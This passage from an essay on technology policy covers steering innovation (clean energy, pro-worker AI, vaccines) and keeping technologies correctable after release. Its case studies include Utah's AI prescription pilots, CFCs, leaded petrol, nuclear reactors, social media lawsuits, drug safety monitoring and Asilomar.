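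The 2012 model relies heavily on research subsidies, but public research spending on clean transport had no significant effect on car patents. For solar energy, by contrast, Vincenzi and Ozabaci found significant effects from both public research spending and feed-in tariffs, which guarantee a price for solar electricity. Their paper, *The Effect of Public Policies on Inducing Technological Change in Solar Energy*, covered patents in eleven countries from 1990 to 2008.

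Aghion and colleagues also simulated future patenting. If fuel prices stayed at their 2005 level, the stock of clean patents would overtake the dirty stock only well after 2030. A permanent worldwide price rise of 40% would bring this forward to 2020. The same rise had much less effect when they removed the influence of past patents from the simulation. Building on earlier work keeps an industry on its old technology, but it also strengthens a policy that moves the industry to a new one. The researchers offered these dates as a rough exploration, not a forecast. The simulation counts inventions, which may take years to affect the cars people drive.

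### The fall in solar prices

Solar panel prices fell roughly tenfold between 2006 and 2015, while many governments paid people to install panels. Gerarden (2018), in *Demanding Innovation*, distinguishes two effects of these subsidies. They increase sales of panels at existing production costs, and the larger market may also encourage manufacturers to find cheaper ways to make them. The extra sales may stop when the subsidy does, but a cheaper production method remains, so an evaluation that counts only the extra sales will undervalue the subsidy. Gerarden estimated a model of competition among panel makers over time to measure both effects.

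Consumer subsidies explain only part of the fall in prices. Raw materials also became cheaper, and governments subsidised manufacturers. Subsidising a manufacturer can lower the price of a panel without lowering the cost of making it, because taxpayers cover the difference.

ITIF's *The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation* (2020) attributes the decline in solar panel prices to China's subsidised rise to dominance in the industry, and warns that such declines can also have drawbacks. One possible drawback, based on the theory of directed technical change, is that research on a different and possibly better kind of solar cell became less attractive as the standard panel became cheaper and its market grew. Public money may therefore have helped solar power compete with coal while entrenching one type of panel.

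### Assisting workers or replacing them

Some economists want to steer AI in a similar way because they worry that it could reduce the demand for workers. Economists usually advise letting technology maximise output and compensating the losers through taxes and benefits. *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) shows when that advice fails.

Suppose one technology would give its owners 100 more and cost workers 20, while another would give the owners 20 more and workers 30 more. The first creates more in total. If the government could transfer money without loss, it could move 50 from owners to workers. Workers would then gain 30, the same as with the second technology, and owners would gain 50 instead of 20. But if administration and avoidance use up half of every transfer, giving workers that 50 costs the owners the full 100 they gained. With these numbers, the second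 technology is better whenever transfers lose more than 37.5% of the money.

Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering is more valuable where social safety nets are less efficient. As technology reduces what workers can earn, steering at first becomes more valuable, but beyond a certain point its value falls and redistribution becomes the better policy. Steering AI towards better jobs therefore suits a period when human work still has considerable market value.

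Korinek describes the research for a general audience in *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, from the Institute for New Economic Thinking. Korinek contrasts driverless vehicles with headsets that guide less skilled workers through complex tasks, and would lower taxes on labour, possibly tax technologies that purely replace workers, and require applicants for public research money to assess the effects on jobs.

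Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* that the market favours AI that replaces workers. Of the three AI tools they imagine for aircraft maintenance, one directs an untrained person with a screwdriver through every step, and another helps a trained mechanic diagnose faults, choose tests and practise on realistic cases. Both could keep aircraft flying, but only the second makes a mechanic's training more valuable.

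A firm might choose the first kind even if it is less productive. Suppose a company earns 100 and splits it equally between shareholders and specialist staff who are hard to replace. An automated system reduces the total to 90 but lets managers cut the staff's share to 30. Shareholders now receive 60, so they gain even though the company earns less. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms do aim automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere. They also blame the US tax system, which taxes hiring people much more heavily than investing in software, and a belief among AI developers that the field's highest goal is a machine that surpasses people at everything.

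Their evidence about AI's current direction is weak. They rely on anecdotes and acknowledge that no authoritative estimates exist. They also expect AI to do better as a collaborator because an automatic system has to be nearly flawless, while a doctor can benefit from an imperfect adviser. That reason becomes weaker as AI becomes more reliable.

The most practical of the nine policy proposals use the government's power as a customer. Public insurance programmes pay for 43% of American health spending, and public money covers 92% of spending on schools. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, could pay for care by nurses who use AI tools to take on more advanced work. A 2009 law set a precedent when it paid hospitals to adopt electronic records and penalised those that did not. Adoption rose from about 10% of hospitals to nearly all in less than a decade. This is good evidence that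 public money can spread a product, but little evidence on whether it can make developers invent a different one.

Joshua Gans, whose model of two uncertain technologies favours liability, disputes the category of "pro-worker AI". His *wtf is pro worker ai* points out that expertise is well paid partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people a skill reduces the pay of those who already had it. Universal education lowered the pay of people who could already read, yet it isn't regarded as bad for workers. Acemoglu and colleagues treat a classroom assistant as a promising example, but it might let less qualified people teach well and so lower teachers' pay. Gans argues that economists should first identify what the market fails to price, as they did with pollution from fossil fuels.

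The criticism is strongest against proposals such as looser professional licensing, which have no clear connection to a bias in AI research. It is weaker against tax reform, because a government can stop taxing labour more heavily than software without deciding which AI products are good for workers.

Another response is to leave the technology alone and share the proceeds. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), output grows while AI spreads, so taxes can leave every group of workers better off. The wage gap between people who complement AI and people who compete with it depends only on how productive AI is, so retraining might help the individuals who move to the better-paid group but would not narrow the gap. Whether this plan is better than steering depends mainly on whether governments would collect and share the money, and Korinek and Stiglitz's argument depends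 on the same question.

Researchers also respond to rewards other than money. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) observes that economic models of innovation rarely examine publication norms, leaderboards and the design of benchmarks, the standard tests on which AI developers compete. A benchmark that scores a model working alone rewards developers for making people unnecessary. For far less than a national subsidy costs, a funder could create a benchmark that scores a person and a model together, which would reward developers for making the model a better assistant.

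### Getting the protection first

Steering can also change the order in which technologies arrive. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed *differential technological development*, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers.

Suppose that in ten years amateurs will be able to make a deadly virus, and that in fifteen years laboratories will be able to produce a vaccine against any new virus within weeks. The world would be exposed for five years. If the chance of an attack is 2% a year, the chance of at least one during that time is about 10%. Slowing all of biology by a decade would postpone the five years of exposure without shortening them. Bringing the vaccine technology forward by five years would eliminate them without any ban.

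The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which governments and charities launched in 2017, runs a programme of this kind, although its founders were thinking mainly of natural outbreaks. CEPI pays companies and universities to develop vaccines. This work needs public money because of the market size effect, as the vaccines have few paying customers until an epidemic starts. CEPI's 100 Days Mission aims to have a vaccine ready for use within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Britain authorised its first Covid-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Researchers are preparing prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses, and could adapt these vaccines when a new member of a family appears.

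### Poor choices, mixed uses and foreign rivals

Followers of Hayek would object that officials cannot know which research will turn out well. This objection is stronger against some policies than others. A government setting a fuel tax needs an estimate of the harm from burning fuel, and car makers can then choose between batteries, hydrogen and smaller engines. CEPI, by contrast, has to choose which virus families to work on. A government subsidizing AI that helps workers has to define such AI, and leading economists cannot agree on a definition. Even proof that a technology is harmful isn't enough to decide where research money should go, since in Gans's model a harmful technology should sometimes get more of it.

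Acemoglu and colleagues concede that public funding can interfere with the competition that separates good ideas from bad ones, and suggest prizes open to many entrants. They note that China subsidises many rival firms and lets most fail, but doubt American politics would tolerate so many publicly funded failures. If the theory is right, though, research favours whichever technology had a head start when government stays out, so the choice is not made on merit alone.

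Research meant for one purpose may also serve another. Aghion and colleagues report that the fuel efficiency of passenger cars rose by only 6.5% between 1980 and 2004, while horsepower rose by 80%, because manufacturers used better engines mostly to sell bigger and faster cars. A grant for engine research could not have prevented this, but a fuel tax would have made the extra power more expensive to use. Similarly, the same AI model can assist a mechanic or direct an untrained replacement, so a hospital or school that buys AI tools is better placed to steer their use than a funder of basic AI research. Protective research can have harmful uses too. A would-be attacker may learn something about dangerous viruses from work on prototype vaccines, so CEPI's funders need to consider who could use each result before the vaccine is ready.

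One country's efforts to steer research may matter even if its rivals do not follow. In a 2009 version of their climate model, Acemoglu and colleagues found that regulation in richer countries alone may prevent a global disaster if clean and dirty energy are close enough substitutes, although coordinated policy would be better. Solar power shows how a technology can spread from one country to others. German electricity customers paid for many early panels, Chinese firms learned to make them cheaply, and buyers around the world benefited from the lower price, though German manufacturers lost much of the business.

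AI that assists workers might not spread easily. Employers in a country that had paid to develop it could import a cheaper system that replaced their staff. The case for a country acting alone is stronger for vaccines, because they protect people whatever foreign laboratories do. But a country that slows its own research on dangerous viruses gains little time if another country continues.

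## Keeping technologies correctable after release

Taxes, subsidies and design methods depend on somebody judging early which features or lines of research will serve society. David Collingridge, who described the dilemma of control, expected many of those judgements to be wrong. Like the philosopher Karl Popper, he thought people cannot avoid errors and should set up ways to find them. He concluded that a society should prefer technologies it can cheaply monitor, change and abandon.

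Genus and Stirling reconstruct the criteria behind this advice. A technology is *corrigible* if people can easily correct particular errors. It is *controllable* if society can redirect its development quickly and at reasonable expense. Collingridge called the expense of correcting a mistaken decision its "control cost". Where nobody can estimate that cost, he favoured the option with the lowest fixed costs, because abandoning it wastes the least money. He also wanted societies to keep several options open rather than rely on one. He valued insensitivity to error, meaning that people can quickly discover and correct a mistake, and that it leaves them only slightly worse off than the right choice would have.

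Suppose a region expects to need another 1,000 megawatts of electricity in ten years. One large power station would cost $2 billion and take ten years to build. Twenty small ones would cost $120 million each, or $2.4 billion, and take two years each. If the forecast is right, the large station saves $400 million. If the region turns out to need only half as much, the planners can stop after ten small stations, having spent $800 million less than the large one would cost. If the chance of needing only half is above one in three, the small stations are cheaper on average, even though the large station costs less per megawatt.

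Collingridge looked for four signs of an inflexible technology: a long lead time, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle. He also noticed that planners may never discover their mistake. Electricity planners who fear shortages more than waste build enough to meet a high forecast of demand. Consumers then use more because supply is plentiful, so the forecast seems right, and nobody learns whether saving energy would have cost less.

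Collingridge's remedy was partly political. He wanted groups that each held a veto to make decisions in small steps, and he wanted continued scrutiny of old technologies as well as new ones. Genus and Stirling infer that governments should not use subsidies to prop up a favoured technology. That is hard to reconcile with the case for subsidising clean energy, and they accept that problems such as climate change, which call for fast and very large changes, raise serious questions about his step-by-step approach. They also fault him for not explaining who counts as an affected party or how weak groups would get a say.

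The four signs fit heavy engineering better than software. A social network needs little capital at first, no long construction period and no special infrastructure beyond the internet, yet its users find it hard to leave because their friends are there.

### Permissions that lapse and products that come back

Regulators can make a product easier to correct even if they cannot influence its engineering. In a *regulatory sandbox*, a new product runs under relaxed or special rules for a limited time while an authority supervises it. Britain's financial regulator opened an early and widely copied one in 2016. In a staged release, the maker supplies a small group first and widens access only if the results are good. Both methods limit how many people a mistake can affect and leave the older way of doing things in place.

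A scheduled review requires an authority to reconsider its decision on a fixed date. An expiry date is stronger, because the permission ends unless somebody renews it. The European Union, for example, normally approves the active ingredient of a new pesticide for no more than ten years. In 2017, after a long dispute, it renewed the weedkiller glyphosate, which many farmers rely on, for only five years. The new expiry date forced member states to reopen the question, but in 2023 they could not assemble the required majority either for or against renewal, and the European Commission renewed it for ten years.

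Recalling a product depends on finding its owners. Governments register cars, so a manufacturer can write to each owner, but nobody registers cigarette lighters. Even with registration, recall can be slow. In 2008 Honda began recalling cars whose Takata airbags could explode and throw out metal fragments. The recalls eventually covered about 67 million airbag inflators in the United States alone. Takata went bankrupt in 2017, and drivers of unrepaired cars were still dying years later. Software can be much easier to repair. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States by sending them an update, but nobody can recall an AI model that people have already downloaded.

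### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah combines several of these tools. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend particular state rules so that a company can test an AI product. These suspensions last one to three years, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. On 5 October 2026 the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year trial in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments, work that normally requires a medical licence.

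ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot in which adults pay $4.99 a month, answer questions about their health and photograph their faces. An AI system then chooses from a set of preapproved topical treatments. It cannot prescribe pills or treat severe acne.

Supervision loosens in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before the patient receives it. For about the next 500, the system issues prescriptions and a physician reviews every one afterwards. After that, physicians check only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology describes this as a weekly check, but according to the company's account, reported by ABC News in *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), physicians review a tenth of the prescriptions each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or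 a referral to a clinician.

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) keeps liability in place during the trial. Nolla may not use its terms of service to disclaim responsibility for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's output. It must still follow every law that the state has not expressly waived, and may not present the waiver as an endorsement. These terms address one worry about sandboxes, that a company might gain both freedom to experiment and immunity from lawsuits.

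The trial does well by Collingridge's criteria. Most mistakes with a skin cream do limited damage, a patient can stop using it, dermatologists are still available, and the state's permission ends after twelve months. But the stages can detect only fairly common problems. If the system seriously harmed one patient in a hundred, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no such case among the first 100 patients. If it harmed one in a thousand, there would be about a 60% chance of seeing none among 500.

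The agreement target is also a rough test. A system that really agreed with physicians 91% of the time would have about a one in ten chance of reaching 95% on a batch of 100 cases by luck. Suppose that in the last stage the system wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month, and one of them was dangerous but caused no obvious side effect. Physicians who checked a tenth of them would have only about a 60% chance of seeing at least one dangerous prescription in the nine months that could remain. Agreement with physicians also does not show whether patients' skin improves or whether the service reaches people who would otherwise have gone without care.

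An earlier trial shows how the state responds to objections. The company Doctronic has been testing an AI system that renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. Physicians review the first 250 patients' cases as they happen and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the trial. Officials refused the next day, saying a physician was still approving every renewal, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They kept the power to change or cancel it and invited the board to review the trial's data. The board could only advise, whereas Collingridge wanted affected groups to have a veto. But board members helped develop the later acne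 trial, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

Early data from the Doctronic trial are reassuring but limited. Physicians agreed with 91% of the system's renewal decisions, and with 97% after a second physician reviewed them, according to ICT&Health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* Those physicians worked for Doctronic, and the state has since begun an independent review. After about three months, the state knew of no serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a user could deliberately exploit.

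A state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the acne system may count as a medical device, in which case it might have needed federal review before the trial began.

### Ozone and lead

Utah planned for correction before the product's release. Most technologies are released without such a plan, and their history shows how much late correction can achieve.

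Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later, before research flights had confirmed the cause of the loss, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit CFC production.

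The Montreal Protocol began with a planned 50% cut in CFCs, and its scheduled reviews helped governments go further. The parties must reassess the controls at least every four years, and a large majority can tighten existing limits for everyone without new ratification. In 1990 they agreed to a complete phase-out, and in 1992 they brought the date forward. Rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. In 2018, air samples revealed an unexpected rise in emissions of one CFC. Scientists traced much of it to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

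CFCs continued to do harm after production ended. Some stay in the air for about a century, and a 2022 scientific assessment for the United Nations projected that ozone over Antarctica would return to its 1980 level only around 2066. Many of the first substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to phase those down too.

Leaded petrol took far longer to control. American companies began selling it in 1923 because lead stopped engines from knocking. In 1924 several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning, and a few cities and states briefly banned the fuel. A federal committee then found no good reason to prohibit it, and sales resumed. Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory relied on industry money, was the leading authority on lead exposure for decades. Genus and Stirling explain that Collingridge used Kehoe's name for the danger of letting a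 few experts dominate a field, because Kehoe's findings led to a mistaken threshold for safe exposure.

The geochemist Clair Patterson challenged that view in 1965, arguing that ordinary Americans carried far more lead than was natural. The Environmental Protection Agency issued limits on lead in petrol in 1973. It also required large filling stations to sell unleaded petrol, because lead ruined the catalytic converters that car makers were about to fit. The average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. The United States ended sales of leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

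Leaded petrol counts as a success only from 1973. Most of the delay in the United States came before then, while industry controlled much of the evidence. Once the government decided to act, the phase-out took a little over twenty years, about as long as the whole CFC case took in rich countries.

### Reactors and petrol cars

The light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water to cool its fuel, owes its lead over other designs to the US Navy. The submarine *Nautilus* first sailed under nuclear power in 1955, and the first large American nuclear power station, which opened two years later, used the same general design. Manufacturers then sold light-water plants at attractive fixed prices. Utilities, engineers and regulators learned how to build and license them, and each new order made the alternatives less appealing. By the late 1960s, American experts recognised that a melted core in a large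 plant could break through the building meant to contain it. Regulators required additional safety systems, but the basic design stayed the same. More than four-fifths of the world's power reactors are still light-water reactors. In December 2023 the US regulator approved construction of a test reactor cooled by molten salt, its first permit in over fifty years for a reactor of another type.

The economist Robin Cowan made this history a standard example of technological lock-in in 1990. It fits Collingridge's signs closely, because a plant takes years to build, costs billions and needs its own fuel industry. But it is weaker evidence that the lock-in was a mistake. Britain and France both built gas-cooled reactors and later turned to light-water designs, partly because of cost, and heavy-water reactors also have safety problems. Nobody knows how the alternatives would have performed after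 the same investment.

Petrol cars are a clearer case of known harm. In the early 1950s the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit showed that exhaust fumes helped form the smog over Los Angeles. California required the first pollution controls on new cars in the 1960s, and later rules made exhaust much cleaner without replacing the engine. Replacing it has taken much longer, because batteries were heavy and expensive and filling stations were already everywhere. In 2024 about four in five new cars worldwide were still neither fully electric nor plug-in hybrids.

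| Technology | Early evidence of harm | First lasting legal limits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 1974 | 1978 in the US, 1987 by treaty | Rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996, after 22 years |
| Leaded petrol | 1924 | 1973 in the US | Road use ended in the US after 72 years and worldwide after 97 |
| Petrol cars | Early 1950s | 1960s in California | Cleaner exhaust, but most new cars still burned fuel after 70 years |
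| Light-water reactors | Late 1960s | 1970s, as added safety systems | Still the dominant design |

Norway shows that the combustion engine's dominance could be reversed. It taxed petrol cars heavily and exempted electric ones from most of those taxes. Fully electric models rose from about 3% of new cars in 2012 to 89% in 2024. The policy worked quickly once good electric cars were on sale, though Norway is rich and has no car industry to protect. Even there, petrol cars stay on the road for many years after people stop buying new ones.

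### Social media in court

A social media company can change its product for every user within days, so it faces far smaller physical obstacles than a reactor operator does. The pressure to change has come largely from lawsuits. Lawyers for young people have targeted design features such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications, because a 1996 law shields internet services from suits over users' posts.

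In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles ruled against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on consecutive days. The Los Angeles jury, which ruled second, found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, as Common Dreams reported in *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The plaintiff, by then a young woman, said she had become addicted to the platforms as a child. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial on undisclosed terms.

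The Los Angeles award was $6 million, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. That is a trivial sum for either company, but the verdict matters because many similar claims are pending. A judge refused to overturn it in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) reported Meta's appeal in July. Such appeals commonly take a year or more, so the verdict is unlikely to be final before 2027.

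The New Mexico case has gone further towards changing the product. In August the court ordered Meta to pay $567 million to address harm to young people, according to the Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). The judge also told Meta to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram, according to MediaPost's *Judge Fines Meta $567M For Creating 'Nuisance'* (2026).

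A court has therefore ordered a modest change to a feature. Ninety hours a month is about three hours a day, so the limit would affect only heavy users, and it depends on Meta knowing their ages. It also does not specify how the feed should choose what to show them. In *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars*, the blogger rawveg (2026) quotes the court as saying it "grants no abatement relief" on one of the matters before it, and describes the feed as unchanged. Courts can also suspend such an order during an appeal. As of December 2026, the litigation has established that companies can be held liable for a product's design, but it has not yet shown that this will lead them to change their designs.

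These verdicts came more than fifteen years after Instagram's launch, and about four and a half years after newspapers published Meta's internal research on teenage users. The response to leaded petrol took longer, but a generation of Instagram users had still grown up in the meantime, and courts cannot undo any harm done to them as teenagers.

### What made correction possible, and how to recognise entrenchment

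Having a usable substitute seems to have mattered most. Refiners could raise the quality of petrol without lead, and drivers noticed little difference at the pump. Refrigerator makers could redesign their products to use other chemicals, and the refrigerators still kept food cold. Electric cars spread once batteries were good enough. Correction is slower when adopting the substitute means replacing a whole system, or when nobody has built the substitute at full scale.

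Having few producers, some of which could gain from the change, also helped. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and it expected to sell substitutes. Car makers needed unleaded petrol to protect their catalytic converters. Governments could also measure the problem by sampling air or blood. Social media has few large producers and is cheap to update, but the criticised features help earn its revenue, and researchers still disagree about how much harm those features do. Having few producers doesn't guarantee that a technology can be corrected, since a few rich companies can also resist change more effectively than many small ones.

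People may keep a technology for good reasons, so its survival does not prove that it is entrenched. Better evidence would be a substitute that performs as well and costs no more, but still fails to spread after the old equipment has worn out. Another sign is an authority renewing a permission mainly because users could not cope without the product, rather than because the evidence on its safety is good. Rising switching costs can give an earlier warning. In the economic model of clean and dirty energy, the subsidy needed to redirect research more than doubled after a delay of four rounds.

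Regulators can measure the loss of alternatives while there is still time to act. Utah officials could track how many clinics still accept patients with ordinary acne, how long those patients wait, and whether the clinics could absorb Nolla's users within a few weeks if the state ended the trial. If waiting times grew each year because doctors had given up this work, ending the trial would become harder even if the AI system had never improved.

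## Can effects be foreseen before deployment?

Supporters of early and late action disagree first about how people discover a technology's harms. If researchers can find the harms while the technology is still off the market, a society can wait and decide with better information. But if the harms appear only in use, a society that waits learns nothing and goes without the benefits.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

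The two economic models that reach opposite conclusions about timing also make opposite assumptions about learning. Acemoglu and Lensman, whose model favours slow adoption, assume that evidence of a disaster arrives at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. They chose this assumption for simplicity, but also defend it by arguing that people can gradually recognise many possible misuses before adoption is widespread. Gans, whose model favours liability, assumes that only actual use can reveal harm.

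In Gans's model, the chance that an existing harm shows itself equals the share of the economy that uses the technology. If µ is the chance of harm beforehand, *I* is that share and no harm appears, then:

*new chance of harm = µ(1 − I) ÷ [µ(1 − I) + (1 − µ)]*

Suppose 100 technologies each have a 30% chance of being harmful, and 30 of them are. If half the economy uses each one, 15 of the harmful ones do visible damage. The other 15 are among the 85 that look safe, so each of those 85 has about an 18% chance of being harmful. If only a tenth of the economy uses each technology, the chance falls only to about 28%. If no one uses them, it stays at 30%, however long the society waits.

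Acemoglu and Lensman update the chance of harm in the same way, but according to how much time has passed instead of how much the technology has been used. At their illustrative learning rate, 14 years with no sign of harm would also lower a 30% chance of harm to about 18%, even if nobody had used the technology.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) compares the two assumptions, which it calls "lab learning" and "learning by doing", in a two-period model. For illustration, suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 10 in each period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 30 in each. Suppose also that a laboratory would find an existing harm half the time, and that the future counts as much as the present. The model then gives the following shares of the economy that should adopt in the first period.

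| How people learn | Can users go back? | Best share if the chance of harm is 30% | Best share if it is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the laboratory | Yes | All | None |
| Only through use | Yes | All | All |
| In the laboratory | No | None | None |
| Only through use | No | About 58% | None |

At a 30% chance of harm, the benefit of 10 slightly exceeds the expected damage of 9, so everyone should adopt the technology at once if adoption can be reversed. If it cannot, a regulator that can run laboratory tests should wait for the results, while one that can learn only from use should allow a large but partial release.

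With a 40% chance of harm, adopting the technology immediately brings an expected loss of 2 in the first period. A regulator that can test it in a laboratory should therefore wait. A regulator without a laboratory should accept the loss if users can later abandon the technology, because there is a 60% chance that it is safe and will bring 10 in the second period. Whether people learn from laboratory tests or from use matters most here, because it determines whether the regulator should delay or allow the same product.

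The history of ozone depletion does not fit well with either the assumption that effects can be foreseen before deployment or the assumption that use will reveal them. Molina and Rowland worked out the danger of CFCs from chemistry before anyone had observed the damage, but companies had already been selling CFCs for more than forty years. Despite decades of widespread use, the danger went unrecognized until researchers studied the question.

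Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption might help people learn, and suggest that later work should examine experiments in a few sectors. Gans, in turn, accepts that laboratory learning works where a product behaves the same way in a test as in the world, as drugs and building materials mostly do. He expects it to work less well where the effects depend on how people respond, as with a new social media algorithm. A test can also be too pessimistic. It might find that AI makes schoolwork harder to assess and students less motivated, but miss new ways of learning that take years to develop.

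### What drug trials miss

Medicine provides the best evidence on testing before release, because regulators keep monitoring drugs after approving them. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010, according to the abstract reprinted in katheride's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent kind) and FDA safety communications. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of the drugs (32%) had at least one of these events, and the median time to the first was 4.2 years.

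A third is a better record than it sounds, because only three of the 123 events were withdrawals. The rest were 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications. Drugs that passed the trials seldom proved too dangerous to sell, but the trials often missed risks serious enough for doctors to need a warning. Trial size explains much of this. Even a few thousand volunteers are too few to reveal a rare side effect, as were the few hundred patients in Utah's acne trial.

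The study shows where testing was least reliable. Psychiatric drugs had almost four times the rate of later safety events. Drugs that received accelerated approval, which rests on early indicators of benefit, had about twice the rate, as did drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline. A regulator can therefore partly predict which approvals will need correcting, and watch those drugs more closely. The study covers only approved drugs, so it cannot show how many harmful drugs the trials kept off the market.

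Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, found that the FDA later took some safety action on 36 of 52 cancer drugs, or 69%. This is much higher than the rate Downing and colleagues found earlier, but it includes ordinary additions to a drug's list of warnings. By their measure, at most 12 of the 52 drugs had a safety event, although many had been on sale for less time than the drugs they studied.

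Their most useful finding is that the FDA later acted on 12 of the 13 drugs for which it had required safety analyses in follow-up studies, compared with 24 of the other 39. The agency may have required the analyses for drugs it already distrusted, but companies probably also found more harm when they had to look for it. A low count of later problems can therefore result from either good trials or poor monitoring.

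In *US postmarketed drug removals*, Bindel and Seifert (2026) counted 166 drugs that left the US market after approval between 1955 and 2026. The FDA withdrew 78 of them and manufacturers discontinued the rest. The removals often involved damage to the liver, heart or blood. Trials are meant to detect physical harms like these, so even in medicine, the field with the most money and experience devoted to foresight, people discover some harms through use.

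### Asilomar

Biologists have twice issued prominent warnings about a new technique before it had hurt anyone. In the early 1970s researchers learned to join DNA from different species (recombinant DNA) and put it into bacteria. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues warned of infectious DNA whose properties "cannot be completely predicted in advance", as *Trust in Science* recounts. They particularly feared experiments with bacterial toxins, antibiotic resistance and viruses that could cause cancer.

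Berg's group asked scientists to voluntarily stop two types of experiment, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. One type gave bacteria a kind of antibiotic resistance their species did not already have. The other attached genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that can pass between bacteria.

In February 1975, scientists, lawyers, physicians and journalists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that researchers should include containment in the design of each experiment and match it as closely as possible to the estimated risk, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*. *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms* reports that they expected the first risk estimates to be little more than intuition but to improve as knowledge grew.

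The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued similar guidelines in 1976. It funded most of the work and could withhold money from anyone who ignored them. The guidelines included a procedure for changing them. Within a few years experience had shown that the dangers were minimal, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, and the NIH relaxed its rules.

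The feared epidemics never came, but Berg and colleagues had said only that nobody knew how large the danger was, and they were right. Years without an accident under strict containment would not have proved the containment unnecessary. Better evidence came after the NIH relaxed the rules, when far more laboratories did such experiments and there was still no sign of the feared diseases.

The false alarm also caused fairly little disruption. The voluntary halt lasted about seven months, and most research then resumed under rules that became looser as knowledge grew. Scientists learned by using the technology, as Gans assumes, but they did so inside laboratories and on a small scale.

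The organisers of the Asilomar conference kept biological weapons off the agenda, although the treaty banning them came into force only a month later. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) marks both events. The Soviet Union had joined the treaty but was already setting up a secret weapons programme that would use genetic engineering. The misuse that the experts set aside turned out to matter more than the accidents they had prepared for, which did not happen.

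### Mirror bacteria

The second alarm concerns mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many of the molecules of life, including DNA and the amino acids in proteins, could take either of two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but living things use mostly one. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes a December 2024 warning from a group of 38 scientists that such organisms could endanger living things.

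The argument that mirror bacteria could be dangerous starts from known biology. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, and the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria also depend on shape. A mirror bacterium might escape both while living on nutrients that have no left-handed or right-handed form. Chemists have already made mirror proteins, which enzymes break down poorly and which tend to provoke weak immune responses. It is less certain that a whole mirror organism could find enough food to spread in the wild.

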